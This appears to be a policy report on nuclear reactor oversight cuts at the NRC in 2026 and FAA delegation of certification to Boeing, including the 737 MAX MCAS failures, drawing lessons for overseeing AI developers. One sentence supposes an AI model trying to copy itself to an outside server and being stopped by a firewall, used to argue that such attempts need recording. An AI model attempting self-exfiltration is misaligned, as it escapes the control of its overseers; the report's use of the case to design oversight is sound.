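Very few plants get that far. Nuclear Engineering International reported that of 95 reactors the NRC assessed for 2025, 90 were in Column 1, five were in Column 2 and none were in Columns 3, 4 or 5. The five were Hope Creek in New Jersey, the second unit of the South Texas Project, VC Summer in South Carolina and both units at Watts Bar in Tennessee. This is good news if the ratings are right, but a scale that gives 95% of reactors the top mark does little to distinguish them. Most of the differences between plants lie in their Green findings, and the NRC has now decided to record fewer of those.

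### The cuts of March 2026

On 25 March 2026, the Commission approved what King calls the most substantial change to the ROP since it began. The change responded to the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the NRC to find improvements in its oversight, and to a presidential order of May 2025 that told it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on reactor owners. The staff argued that the industry's performance had improved over 25 years while inspection hours had hardly changed, and that inspectors spent a lot of time on some procedures and found almost nothing.

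King's table compares yearly inspection hours under the existing programme with those the staff proposed, based on a typical site with two pressurised water reactors.

| Type of inspection | Hours before | Staff proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
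| Indicators, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** | **−38%** |

Some of the saving came from July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to check the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the usual number. The rest came from merging procedures, doing them less often or trimming their hours, including those for boric acid corrosion. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC also plans to stop staging its own mock attacks on plants after the current three-year cycle and to watch exercises run by the companies instead.

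The claim that inspection hours had hardly changed was weak. King compared 2,165 hours in 2000 with 2,012 now (the table gives a slightly different total). Crowell, one of the NRC's five commissioners, called this "somewhat misleading" in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* because hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The NRC had therefore already cut inspection by about 15% from its peak. Crowell still voted for the proposal.

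The plan kept the minimum of two residents per plant but changed their work. It cut the residents' own procedures by a net 232 hours a year per site. In exchange, the staff wanted them to spend 40 to 80 hours a year helping with engineering inspections and about 60 on security, emergency preparedness and similar work that regional specialists used to cover. They would also act as a reserve when a plant needed extra inspection, because the staff expected the regional offices to have fewer people.

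In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), Marzano supported the plan but worried about overloading the residents. Marzano wanted the staff to check that residents would still get enough technical support from the regional offices, whose inspections the NRC was cutting. The Commission responded by ordering extra training. It also asked the staff to prepare regional inspectors to work on licensing new plants "as the agency's resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing", according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

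### The rule that a problem must have an effect

The second part of the revision changed the test for whether a problem is more than minor. Inspectors used to ask, among other things, whether they could reasonably view the problem as a precursor to a significant event, or whether it could lead to a more serious safety concern. Two equally experienced inspectors could answer differently. The number of Green findings varied widely between NRC regions, and the gap peaked in 2013. The NRC narrowed it with training in 2015 but gave that training only once, and new inspectors who never had it have since replaced many of the earlier ones.

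Inspectors now look for an actual effect. For equipment that responds to accidents, this usually means the equipment didn't work, or a corrected calculation shows it wouldn't have worked when needed. For events that upset the reactor, it means something like an unplanned shutdown. A problem that only reduces the safety margin or might cause trouble later is normally minor.

The NRC staff reasonably complained that, under the old test, the same Green label could cover a calculation error with no consequences and an error that disabled a safety system, so the public couldn't tell them apart. The residents' best findings would probably still count under the new test, because at Browns Ferry and Kewaunee, where residents questioned an oil leak and a testing procedure, the equipment would have failed in an accident.

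But the new test gives up some early warning. According to the NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*, the staff considered whether a strict rule would stop inspectors from documenting repeated failures that a plant quickly repairs without asking why they keep happening. They added two safeguards. If headquarters agrees, inspectors can still document a problem that had no actual effect if it is new, keeps coming back or seriously reduces the margin. Inspection reports will also list the plant's own records of noteworthy smaller problems, so that later inspectors can check whether it fixed them.

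The staff also expected side effects on how the NRC monitors safety culture. The NRC looks for patterns in the causes of findings and flags a plant if, for example, at least 20 findings in a year involve human error or poor decisions. With fewer findings recorded, fewer plants will reach 20, so the staff expected to have to change the thresholds.

A test that counts only actual effects would work badly for overseeing AI developers. If a model tried to copy itself to an outside server and a firewall stopped it, there would be no effect to report, but an embedded evaluator should still record the attempt.

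### What the Commission changed, and who objected

The Commission did not adopt the staff's plan unchanged. The staff had proposed abolishing a team inspection, held every two years, in which inspectors from outside the plant check whether the company finds and fixes its own problems. Over ten years, the wider procedure that includes this inspection had produced 972 findings, more than any other procedure, 12 of them White. None of those 12 came from the team visits, so the staff wanted to leave the work to resident inspectors and send a team only if something seemed wrong.

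Crowell thought this missed the purpose of the visits. The team was there to judge whether the company's system for catching problems worked, and a company with a good system should have few White findings. The new screening test also made the visits more important, because many problems would now appear only in the company's own records. Marzano warned that the combined changes could turn a proactive process into a reactive one.

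The Commission kept the inspection but scheduled it every three years, cut the team from four inspectors to two, and limited the scope to the company's corrective action programme. Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, NRC slides on the new programme, put the inspection time at about 35 hours a year and 105 to 121 hours per visit. The procedure the NRC issued on 1 September 2026 allows only 64 to 81 hours per visit.

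The Commission cut engineering inspections further than the staff had asked. In these inspections, specialists look for hidden design faults and equipment that is close to failing. The staff had proposed a smaller inspection of 175 hours every year. At the urging of its chairman, Ho Nieh, the Commission chose to hold it every three years instead, which averages about 58 hours a year. Nieh argued that inspectors could sample engineering work through other procedures. Crowell had asked for no further reductions until the NRC had reviewed the new arrangement, and Marzano had called the yearly inspection one of the agency's most effective tools. The yearly inspection was also the first of four reasons the staff gave for believing that the cuts, taken together, would leave enough oversight of safety culture.

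Adding the team inspection and subtracting the engineering hours gives about 1,160 hours a year, a cut of roughly 42%. The NRC's March 2026 fact sheet, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, still gives 38%.

Some of the strongest criticism came from inside the agency. Region III, which oversees plants in the Midwest, refused to concur with the staff paper. The NRC has not published the formal objection to the new screening test. Crowell described a differing staff view that loosening the test and dropping the team inspection would together be a major departure from graduated oversight, because small problems could go unrecorded until they became large. Keeping a smaller team inspection partly addresses that concern.

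The staff acknowledged other disadvantages. Without large teams studying a plant's design, inspectors might miss long-standing faults. Fewer inspections could delay the discovery of early signs of decline. Inspectors with more freedom to choose their samples might become less consistent between regions, the problem the new screening test was meant to solve. Outsiders might also lose confidence in the programme if they saw fewer findings.

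Crowell's broadest worry was that the NRC was again shifting its attention from operating plants to licensing new ones. Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had concluded that the agency was too preoccupied with licensing to pay enough attention to plants already running.

The staff plan to finish assessing the changes by December 2028, and the Commission has said they can restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly. The staff can also make further cuts more easily. According to Morgan Lewis, they will now usually be able to make changes to the ROP that used to need the Commission's approval once they have informed the commissioners, sometimes in non-public notes.

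Crowell wanted the staff to specify by the end of 2026 what evidence would show that the cuts had harmed oversight, but the Commission's instructions don't include this request. Without those criteria, the assessment could be hard to interpret, because the new test will reduce the number of Green findings whether or not companies run their plants better.

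## The view that company employees can certify for the government, as in aviation

A resident inspector who finds a problem has to take it to the NRC, which decides what to do. An FAA designee usually works for the manufacturer but makes the decision on the government's behalf.

### What the FAA certifies and what it may delegate

An airliner normally needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, and a production certificate covers the factory's system for building copies of it. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which is the FAA's finding that the factory built it to the approved design, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

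The U.S. Code's section *Issuance of certificates* lets the FAA Administrator delegate to a "qualified private person" the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires, and the issuing of the certificate itself. The Administrator can withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason. Anyone affected by a designee's decision can ask the FAA to reconsider it, and the FAA must change or reverse it if it finds the decision unreasonable.

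### From individual designees to company units

Congress first allowed this kind of delegation in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a 2024 report by a panel that Congress ordered to examine Boeing. The best-known designees are individuals, such as the doctors who examine pilots and the engineers who approve parts of a design. Many of those engineers worked for manufacturers, but the FAA appointed and supervised them individually.

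In 1956 the government also began delegating to whole organisations. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) describes three schemes. One let approved manufacturers carry out certification work, one let manufacturers, airlines and repair stations alter existing designs, and one let airlines and repair stations develop major repairs. A 2005 rule replaced all three with the ODA, which covered more tasks and was open to more organisations. The FAA finished moving companies to the ODA in November 2009.

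With the ODA, the FAA began supervising the company, which chooses its unit members and checks their work. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Congress limited the company's freedom. Since January 2022, the U.S. Code has required companies that design aircraft or their parts to get the FAA's approval for each new unit member. The company still picks the candidate, and the FAA has 30 days to accept or reject them.

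About 80 organisations held an ODA in 2015, including airlines, manufacturers and repair facilities. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, a manufacturer may have authority to approve changes to its own products, and a repair station to approve the technical data for repairs. The FAA wants to rely more on such organisations. In March 2026 it replaced its main ODA procedures, and the new version will eventually reduce the number of individual designees because organisations are easier to manage, according to *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) by NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses.

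### How a company employee makes a finding for the FAA

A manufacturer that wants to change, say, the wiring of a fuel pump on an existing airliner typically begins with a certification plan. The plan describes the change, lists the applicable regulations and explains how the company will show that the new wiring meets each one, for instance through a laboratory test or a calculation. It also helps the FAA and the company settle who will make each finding of compliance.

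The FAA decides which findings to keep. It has most reason to keep those that involve new technology or an unsettled reading of a regulation, and to delegate the familiar ones. In 2020 Congress barred it from delegating findings about a feature whose failure could be catastrophic until it has checked any assumptions the design makes about human behaviour, unless the task is routine. A spark in a fuel tank could destroy an aircraft, so this rule might well apply to the wiring, though its design depends little on what people do. A cockpit warning that works only if pilots react within a few seconds would need much more checking.

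The company's engineers then run the tests and write them up. An ODA unit member with authority over electrical systems reviews the drawings and results, and may have watched the tests. If they show compliance, the unit member signs a form identifying the documents and the regulations they satisfy. The finding then counts as the FAA's, and no FAA engineer has to repeat the work. If they don't show compliance, the unit member should refuse to sign, and the company has to change the design, find better evidence or take the question to the FAA. If the FAA has kept a finding for itself, the unit member can recommend approval, but an FAA engineer decides.

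Once the findings are complete, the FAA approves the change, or the unit does if it has that authority. A unit may perform only the functions listed in the company's procedures manual, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorized functions*.

A unit member answers to both the company and the FAA. The company employs and supervises the member, but the FAA's expert panel says that anyone performing a delegated function is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. Boeing's unit is part of its safety office, which the company separated from the design engineers in 2021. Boeing still sets the unit members' pay, and the panel thought this left room for retaliation.

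### How much the FAA delegates, and who checks

The FAA delegates most certification work at the largest manufacturers. In 2015, the Inspector General reported that one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The FAA had delegated 87% of the certification of the 737 MAX by 2016, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. These percentages don't show which decisions the FAA kept. Delegating 90% of them might be sensible if the FAA kept the most dangerous 10%.

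Boeing is the only ODA holder with its own dedicated FAA office. By the time of a 2021 audit, that office had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers and technical project managers, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Boeing's unit had 1,500 people, or about 32 for each member of the FAA office and 60 for each engineer or project manager. The expert panel later reported that the unit had over 1,000 people.

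Elsewhere, a team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees each ODA along with its other work. When the Inspector General examined the system in 2015, the teams relied mainly on an annual 18-item checklist and an audit every two years. On the six teams the auditors reviewed, 70 of 159 engineers and inspectors had not completed the minimum number of inspections. One inspector oversaw nearly 400 people doing manufacturing work on the FAA's behalf but reviewed the work of only nine. The auditors' statistician thought almost 60 would have been an appropriate sample. At suppliers, the FAA checked only 4% of the people certifying on its behalf.

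The teams also spent a lot of time on minor problems. About half of the 123 findings from audits at five companies concerned things like paperwork errors. One company had used its marketing name instead of its official name on a technical document. Another had left informal notes in a project folder, and the company and the FAA took more than a year to resolve this.

Both the FAA and the industry thought the agency should review companies' systems rather than individual approvals. FAA staff would ask whether a company has the people and procedures to reach sound decisions, much as a bank examiner asks how a bank decides which loans to make. According to an FAA notice, the procedures that took effect in 2026 adopt this approach. It should suit a small team better than checking individual approvals, but it makes the FAA depend even more on the company's procedures working as described.

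### The case for delegation

Delegation lets the FAA concentrate on safety-critical or novel questions while industry specialists handle more routine ones, according to the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*. A company engineer who has spent years on fuel systems knows their history, has the test data and can point out a problem while the design is still cheap to change. An FAA engineer would have to learn much of this from the manufacturer anyway.

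The weakness in this argument is that a company can let expertise decline in the teams doing the FAA's delegated work. The expert panel found that Boeing had enough unit members but that they were becoming less experienced, because many senior staff had left during the pandemic. The remaining experts were doing more of the delegated work, which left them less time to train others, and some engineers outside Washington state felt isolated. Boeing's specialists in how pilots interact with the flight deck had set the industry standard when the company designed the 757 and 767. They then lost influence through reorganisations and downsizing, though Boeing told the panel that it was rebuilding the group.

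Defenders also argue that the FAA has no realistic alternative. In 2015 it had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers. Even the Inspector General, a heavy critic of the programme, accepted that FAA employees couldn't oversee every part of the industry. The FAA still has trouble recruiting, training and keeping inspectors, and it plans to keep relying heavily on delegation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* (2024). This is a good argument for delegating a great deal, but it doesn't follow that 47 people were enough to oversee Boeing. Congress could pay for a larger office and keep the designees.

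In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had issued all of them itself since 2019 for the 737 MAX and since 2022 for the 787. Boeing and the FAA would now issue certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) argued that this would free more of its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends and check that Boeing's workers could report safety problems without retribution.

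This is sensible, because an inspector who sees only the finished aircraft can miss what happened on the assembly line. Apollo Research makes a similar complaint about tests on finished AI models. But delegation frees up inspectors' time without ensuring that they spend it where the risk is. The Inspector General's 2015 audit found that only one of the six FAA offices it visited was using data to plan inspections. The Congressional Research Service reports that another audit, in 2024, found inspectors still concentrating too heavily on daytime activities and familiar processes.

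The same episode shows another advantage of delegation. The FAA could take back one function while Boeing kept building aircraft, which was much easier than closing a factory. It could do this only because it had enough people to issue the certificates itself. Deciding when to return the authority was harder. In the letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell objected that FAA officials had asked in August 2023 to return it, citing improved quality, when the agency's own data showed a decline. Auditors had urged the FAA to set measurable criteria first, and it agreed to set them by 30 September 2025. It resumed limited delegation on 29 September, after what it called a thorough review.

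The broadest argument is that flying has become extremely safe under this system. From 2013 to 2022, US airlines flew more than 175 million hours and had six fatal crashes, which killed 15 people, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about one fatal crash every 29 million hours. Design flaws and manufacturing defects have seldom played a significant part in commercial crashes, so the certification system has presumably contributed to this safety record.

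However, delegation is only one possible explanation. Pilot training, air traffic control, better engines and the investigation of past accidents contributed, and nobody can compare the record with that of a similar country whose regulator made every finding itself. The figures also cover only US airlines, so they leave out the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines flying an aircraft the FAA had certified.

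### What delegation would mean for AI

The closest AI equivalent would be a developer's own safety staff with a legal duty to the government. An agency would authorise some of these employees to determine, on its behalf, whether a model met a published requirement, such as that the company's monitoring covered every agent running on its internal systems. The developer couldn't deploy the model, perhaps even internally, until one of them approved it. The agency could overrule these employees or withdraw their authority, and the law could punish managers who interfered.

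Having employees certify for the government would have some advantages over bringing in outsiders. Safety staff already know the systems and have access to the logs, and the developer wouldn't need to worry about them taking its secrets to a competitor. They could also refuse to certify a system, whereas an embedded evaluator working under a contract can usually only report a concern. Employees who object to a launch today may have only company policy to support them.

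The FAA can delegate certification only because it has the power to grant or refuse a certificate, and a developer doesn't currently need a federal certificate to deploy a model. Designees also need standards to certify against, which AI mostly lacks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Without them, a safety employee's certification would be based on little more than personal opinion.

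Designees also have a narrower job than resident inspectors. They check the items in the certification plan, while residents walk around the plant and may notice something nobody thought to ask about, as they did with the test procedure at Kewaunee. Many of the worrying events at AI developers have been surprises, so designees who only certified a list of known requirements would miss many of them.

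People who propose "FAA-style" regulation of AI generally mean government approval, not delegation to company employees. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed what Khan calls an FAA-style testing regime, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed the tests. The comparison is based on the FAA's power to ground aircraft and leaves out that the FAA relies on manufacturers' employees for most of the findings behind its approvals.

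Other proposals give the work to outsiders. Bennett wants government supervisors, and Leicht wants independent evaluators backed by the government. OpenAI's blueprint, also from June 2026, would have the government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluate models before release and would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These auditors would resemble designees more than CAISI's testers would, since developers would choose and pay them, but they wouldn't be company employees or make decisions for the government.

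In analyzing the OpenAI blueprint, Khan raises the same staffing problem that led the FAA to delegate. The government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise, but it lacks the developers' access to models, methods and talent. Khan thinks it could acquire these, and suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

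There are few AI developers, but the need to delegate depends more on how many technical decisions each one makes. The FAA, for example, delegates a great deal to Boeing alone. A developer that keeps retraining its models and giving them new tools could produce more decisions than a government team could review, especially if the rules covered internal deployment. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. An agency that expected to miss deadlines often might be better off delegating the simpler findings to company safety staff who have a legal duty, and keeping its own testers for the hardest ones.

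## What the Boeing 737 MAX showed about delegation

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover. Boeing employees had approved much of the design for the FAA, so the crashes became the best-known argument against delegation. But delegation was only part of what went wrong. FAA offices also failed to share what they knew about MCAS, and Boeing kept important facts from them.

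### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how it handled. Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier models, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). That consistency mattered commercially because Southwest Airlines, a key early customer, wanted its 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training.

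MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a sensor showed a high angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. The MAX had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down in ordinary flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it. The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

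Boeing first designed MCAS for steadily tightening turns at high speed, an unusual manoeuvre in which the control column would not otherwise have felt the way the regulations required. Test flights then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Because air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, MCAS had to move the stabiliser further. The FAA later convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA itself, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, which produced *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel's chair described the change as one from a "relatively benign system" to a "much more aggressive" one.

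The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs both accidents. The day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain didn't mention the cutoff in the maintenance log. The next day, another crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

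On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight began giving false readings after a normal takeoff. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and the crash killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The captains of this flight and the earlier Lion Air flight each had more than 5,000 flight hours, though some people blamed the pilots or the airlines' maintenance for the crashes.

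### The four-second assumption

Aircraft designers grade each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the grade determines how unlikely the failure has to be. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as "minor" and its activation when it shouldn't activate as "hazardous", one grade below "catastrophic".

The chance of a hazardous failure must be no more than 1 in 10 million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of the system failing by the chance that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions, which it put at 1 in 1,000. The system therefore needed a failure rate of only 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this was not a standard way to show compliance, and thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights. The figure also looks too low in hindsight, since both crashes began within minutes of an ordinary takeoff.

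Boeing's rating depended even more on how quickly pilots would react. FAA guidance often assumed one second to recognise a malfunction and three to respond. At its faster setting, MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily. In a revised assessment in 2016, Boeing concluded that the result would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react. One of its test pilots had taken longer than that in a simulator.

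The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the four-second figure. The three-second part dated back decades, to a time when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. The FAA had also written the guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer reaction times, even when the pilots expected the event.

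Part of the failure lay in the FAA's standard. A conscientious designee or FAA engineer could have checked MCAS against the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds and approved it. The same thing could happen at an AI developer if an evaluator correctly certified that the company met a badly chosen threshold.

### What the FAA delegated, and when

The FAA at first kept most of the certification work on the MAX. In late 2013, it had delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737*. Three years later, the number of plans had grown to 91 and the FAA had delegated 79 of them. By March 2017, when it certified the aircraft, it had delegated all 91. These figures come from a timeline that the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG,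 2020) compiled at the request of the Secretary of Transportation. The office left recommendations for a later audit.

The delegated work included MCAS. An FAA engineer reviewed Boeing's safety assessment and recommended approving the company's request to take over responsibility for the system. He later told investigators that he hadn't known MCAS had become more powerful. The FAA had delegated a dangerous system that it believed was fairly routine.

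The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify which changes from an earlier model were significant, according to a later Inspector General's audit reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737* (Gates, 2021). Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. A regulator can sensibly delegate according to risk, but only if it ranks the risks itself or can check the company's ranking.

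The FAA's Boeing office was poorly placed to check Boeing's work. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, its engineers had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated while also supervising Boeing's unit, and some had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX. The review suggested that staff shortages may have left too few specialists on the project. It also found that the FAA's certification staff included very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

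### Who knew that MCAS had changed

The FAA had more information than any of its offices used. Its test pilots knew in the summer of 2016 that MCAS now operated at low speed, but the people making decisions that depended on this did not.

| Person or group | What they knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FAA test pilots | That MCAS now covered low speeds | They flew the MAX in the last months of certification |
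| FAA engineer reviewing the safety assessment | Only the earlier, weaker design | He recommended delegating MCAS to Boeing |
| FAA official responsible for manuals and training | Only the earlier, weaker design | The official agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA | That repeated activation and a faulty sensor might be dangerous | He raised the concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't tell the FAA |

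The decision to leave MCAS out of the draft manual meant that the FAA board assessing pilot training wasn't fully aware of the system and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. Pilots then flew the aircraft without knowing it had software that could take control of the stabiliser.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review attributed much of the FAA's ignorance to information arriving in fragments that went to disconnected groups. According to the review, if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a formal document in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle how to handle an unusual design. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not anticipated. An issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

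The FAA asked for the details of MCAS only after the first crash. In January 2019, it began an internal review of how it had certified the system, and several of its engineers said this was the first time they had seen a full picture of how MCAS worked. The review concluded that nobody could have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed in March, and they never finished it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

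This is good evidence that persistent questions from government engineers could have exposed the problem before certification. But the FAA was asking after a crash, so it knew which system to ask about.

### What Boeing held back

Minutes of an internal meeting in June 2013 show that Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system, the speed trim function, to avoid prompting the FAA to require more pilot training. The House committee found that a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with the plan. In early meetings, Boeing gave the FAA only a brief description of MCAS, with few details.

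Boeing also withheld from the FAA the revised hazard assessment, with its ten-second limit, and an analysis that found the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor could be catastrophic but was too unlikely to matter. Boeing classed the sensor analysis as an internal document that the FAA did not have to review. When it asked to remove MCAS from the manual, it did not tell the responsible FAA official that the software had become more powerful.

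The House committee calls this a "culture of concealment" and includes an example unrelated to the manual. The MAX had an alert to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The FAA had certified the alert as a standard feature, but it did not work on most of the aircraft. After Boeing learned this, it kept delivering the planes without telling the FAA or pilots.

The minutes are strong evidence that Boeing shaped its description of MCAS to get a particular outcome from the regulator. The simulator result is weaker evidence of deception because, as the committee acknowledges, no rule required Boeing to share it. A disclosure requirement would have helped with the simulator result, but it would not stop a company from describing a new system as a small change to an old one.

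The Transportation Department's general counsel responded that certification "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers". Every embedded overseer depends on the company for information to some extent, but a resident inspector at a nuclear plant can read the operators' logs without waiting for the company to submit them. The FAA's engineers mainly saw documents that Boeing had chosen or was obliged to send.

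### Whether delegation itself was at fault

The official investigators agreed about most of the facts but not about how much to blame delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. Most aviation authorities delegate. But on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work independently. The review also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who carried out the delegated work.

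The House committee concluded that "excessive" delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight, and that the structure of that oversight created inherent conflicts of interest. It documented several cases in which Boeing's authorised employees failed to pass on important information. It also argued that the problem went beyond the designees, because FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing when the agency's own technical experts judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe. In a draft internal survey, 43% of FAA respondents thought the agency delegated too much.

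The technical review is the better source on aircraft design, though the FAA chose its questions and the team worked for about five months. Democratic staff wrote the House report, but it has stronger evidence on what Boeing employees knew because they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews and help from whistleblowers.

Neither group thought the FAA had supervised Boeing adequately, but they disagree about whether better supervision would be enough while the people making the findings still work for the manufacturer. The Boeing employee who raised concerns in 2016 had noticed the problems that later contributed to both crashes, as supporters of delegation expect of people who know the aircraft well. But his colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and the FAA never heard about them. An FAA engineer in his place would have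 had less to fear from telling the agency, but might not have known the aircraft well enough to notice the problems.

The Department of Transportation Inspector General's 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but that the process led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. It also found that Boeing's unit was not adequately independent.

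The senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee defended the FAA, saying that it had followed its certification process as it then stood and had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now needed to re-examine (*Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing*, Air Freight News, 2020). This is a fair defence against the charge that FAA staff ignored their duties, but a poor defence of the process because, as the House committee pointed out, an aircraft that met the rules had crashed twice within five months.

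The Changed Product Rule helps to explain how this happened. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the rule generally requires an assessment of the changed parts and the parts those changes affect, rather than the whole aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that the rule did not adequately cover how changes combine or how pilots would cope with them. The reviewers still weren't certain that the MAX met every regulation, and they asked the FAA to check its compliance with several, including one on how an aircraft must behave in a stall.

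### What Congress changed in 2020

Before the crashes, Congress had been trying to simplify certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. During the 20-month grounding, it turned to stricter oversight, and in December 2020 passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

The Act kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over who joins a manufacturer's unit and required it to check assumptions about human behaviour. If that requirement had applied earlier, the FAA would probably have had to examine the four-second assumption itself before delegating MCAS to Boeing. The Act also requires makers of airliners to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, whether or not the work is delegated. It also created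 the expert panel that later examined Boeing's safety culture.

These changes address delegation and disclosure more directly than the lack of communication inside the FAA. The Inspector General made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA agreed to all of them, although it gave itself almost five years to act on many so it could coordinate with foreign regulators. In June 2026, the Inspector General still listed two as open. One was to update the Changed Product Rule, and the other was to require the FAA group that judges how pilots will use an aircraft to formally document its approvals, including the flight tests behind them.

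Boeing also still seemed to have too much influence while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation of whistleblower complaints found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests, during that period, of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### The door plug

The FAA also took back some of Boeing's authority over production, though not over design. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of manufacturing problems. Boeing kept its ODA throughout, but in May 2022 the FAA extended it for three years instead of the usual five. The manager of the FAA's Boeing office said he expected to see better independence and less interference with unit members by the next renewal.

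In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The fuselage had left the supplier's plant in Wichita with damaged rivets the previous August. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton opened the plug to reach the rivets. Investigators found that nobody had put back the bolts that held the plug in place.

Boeing did not have the authority to issue this aircraft's airworthiness certificate. The FAA had been issuing all 737 MAX certificates itself since 2019. Its certification at the end of production did not catch the missing bolts, because the cabin wall covers the plug by the time the aircraft is finished. To catch them, an inspector would have needed to be there during the repair or to notice that the paperwork for it was incomplete.

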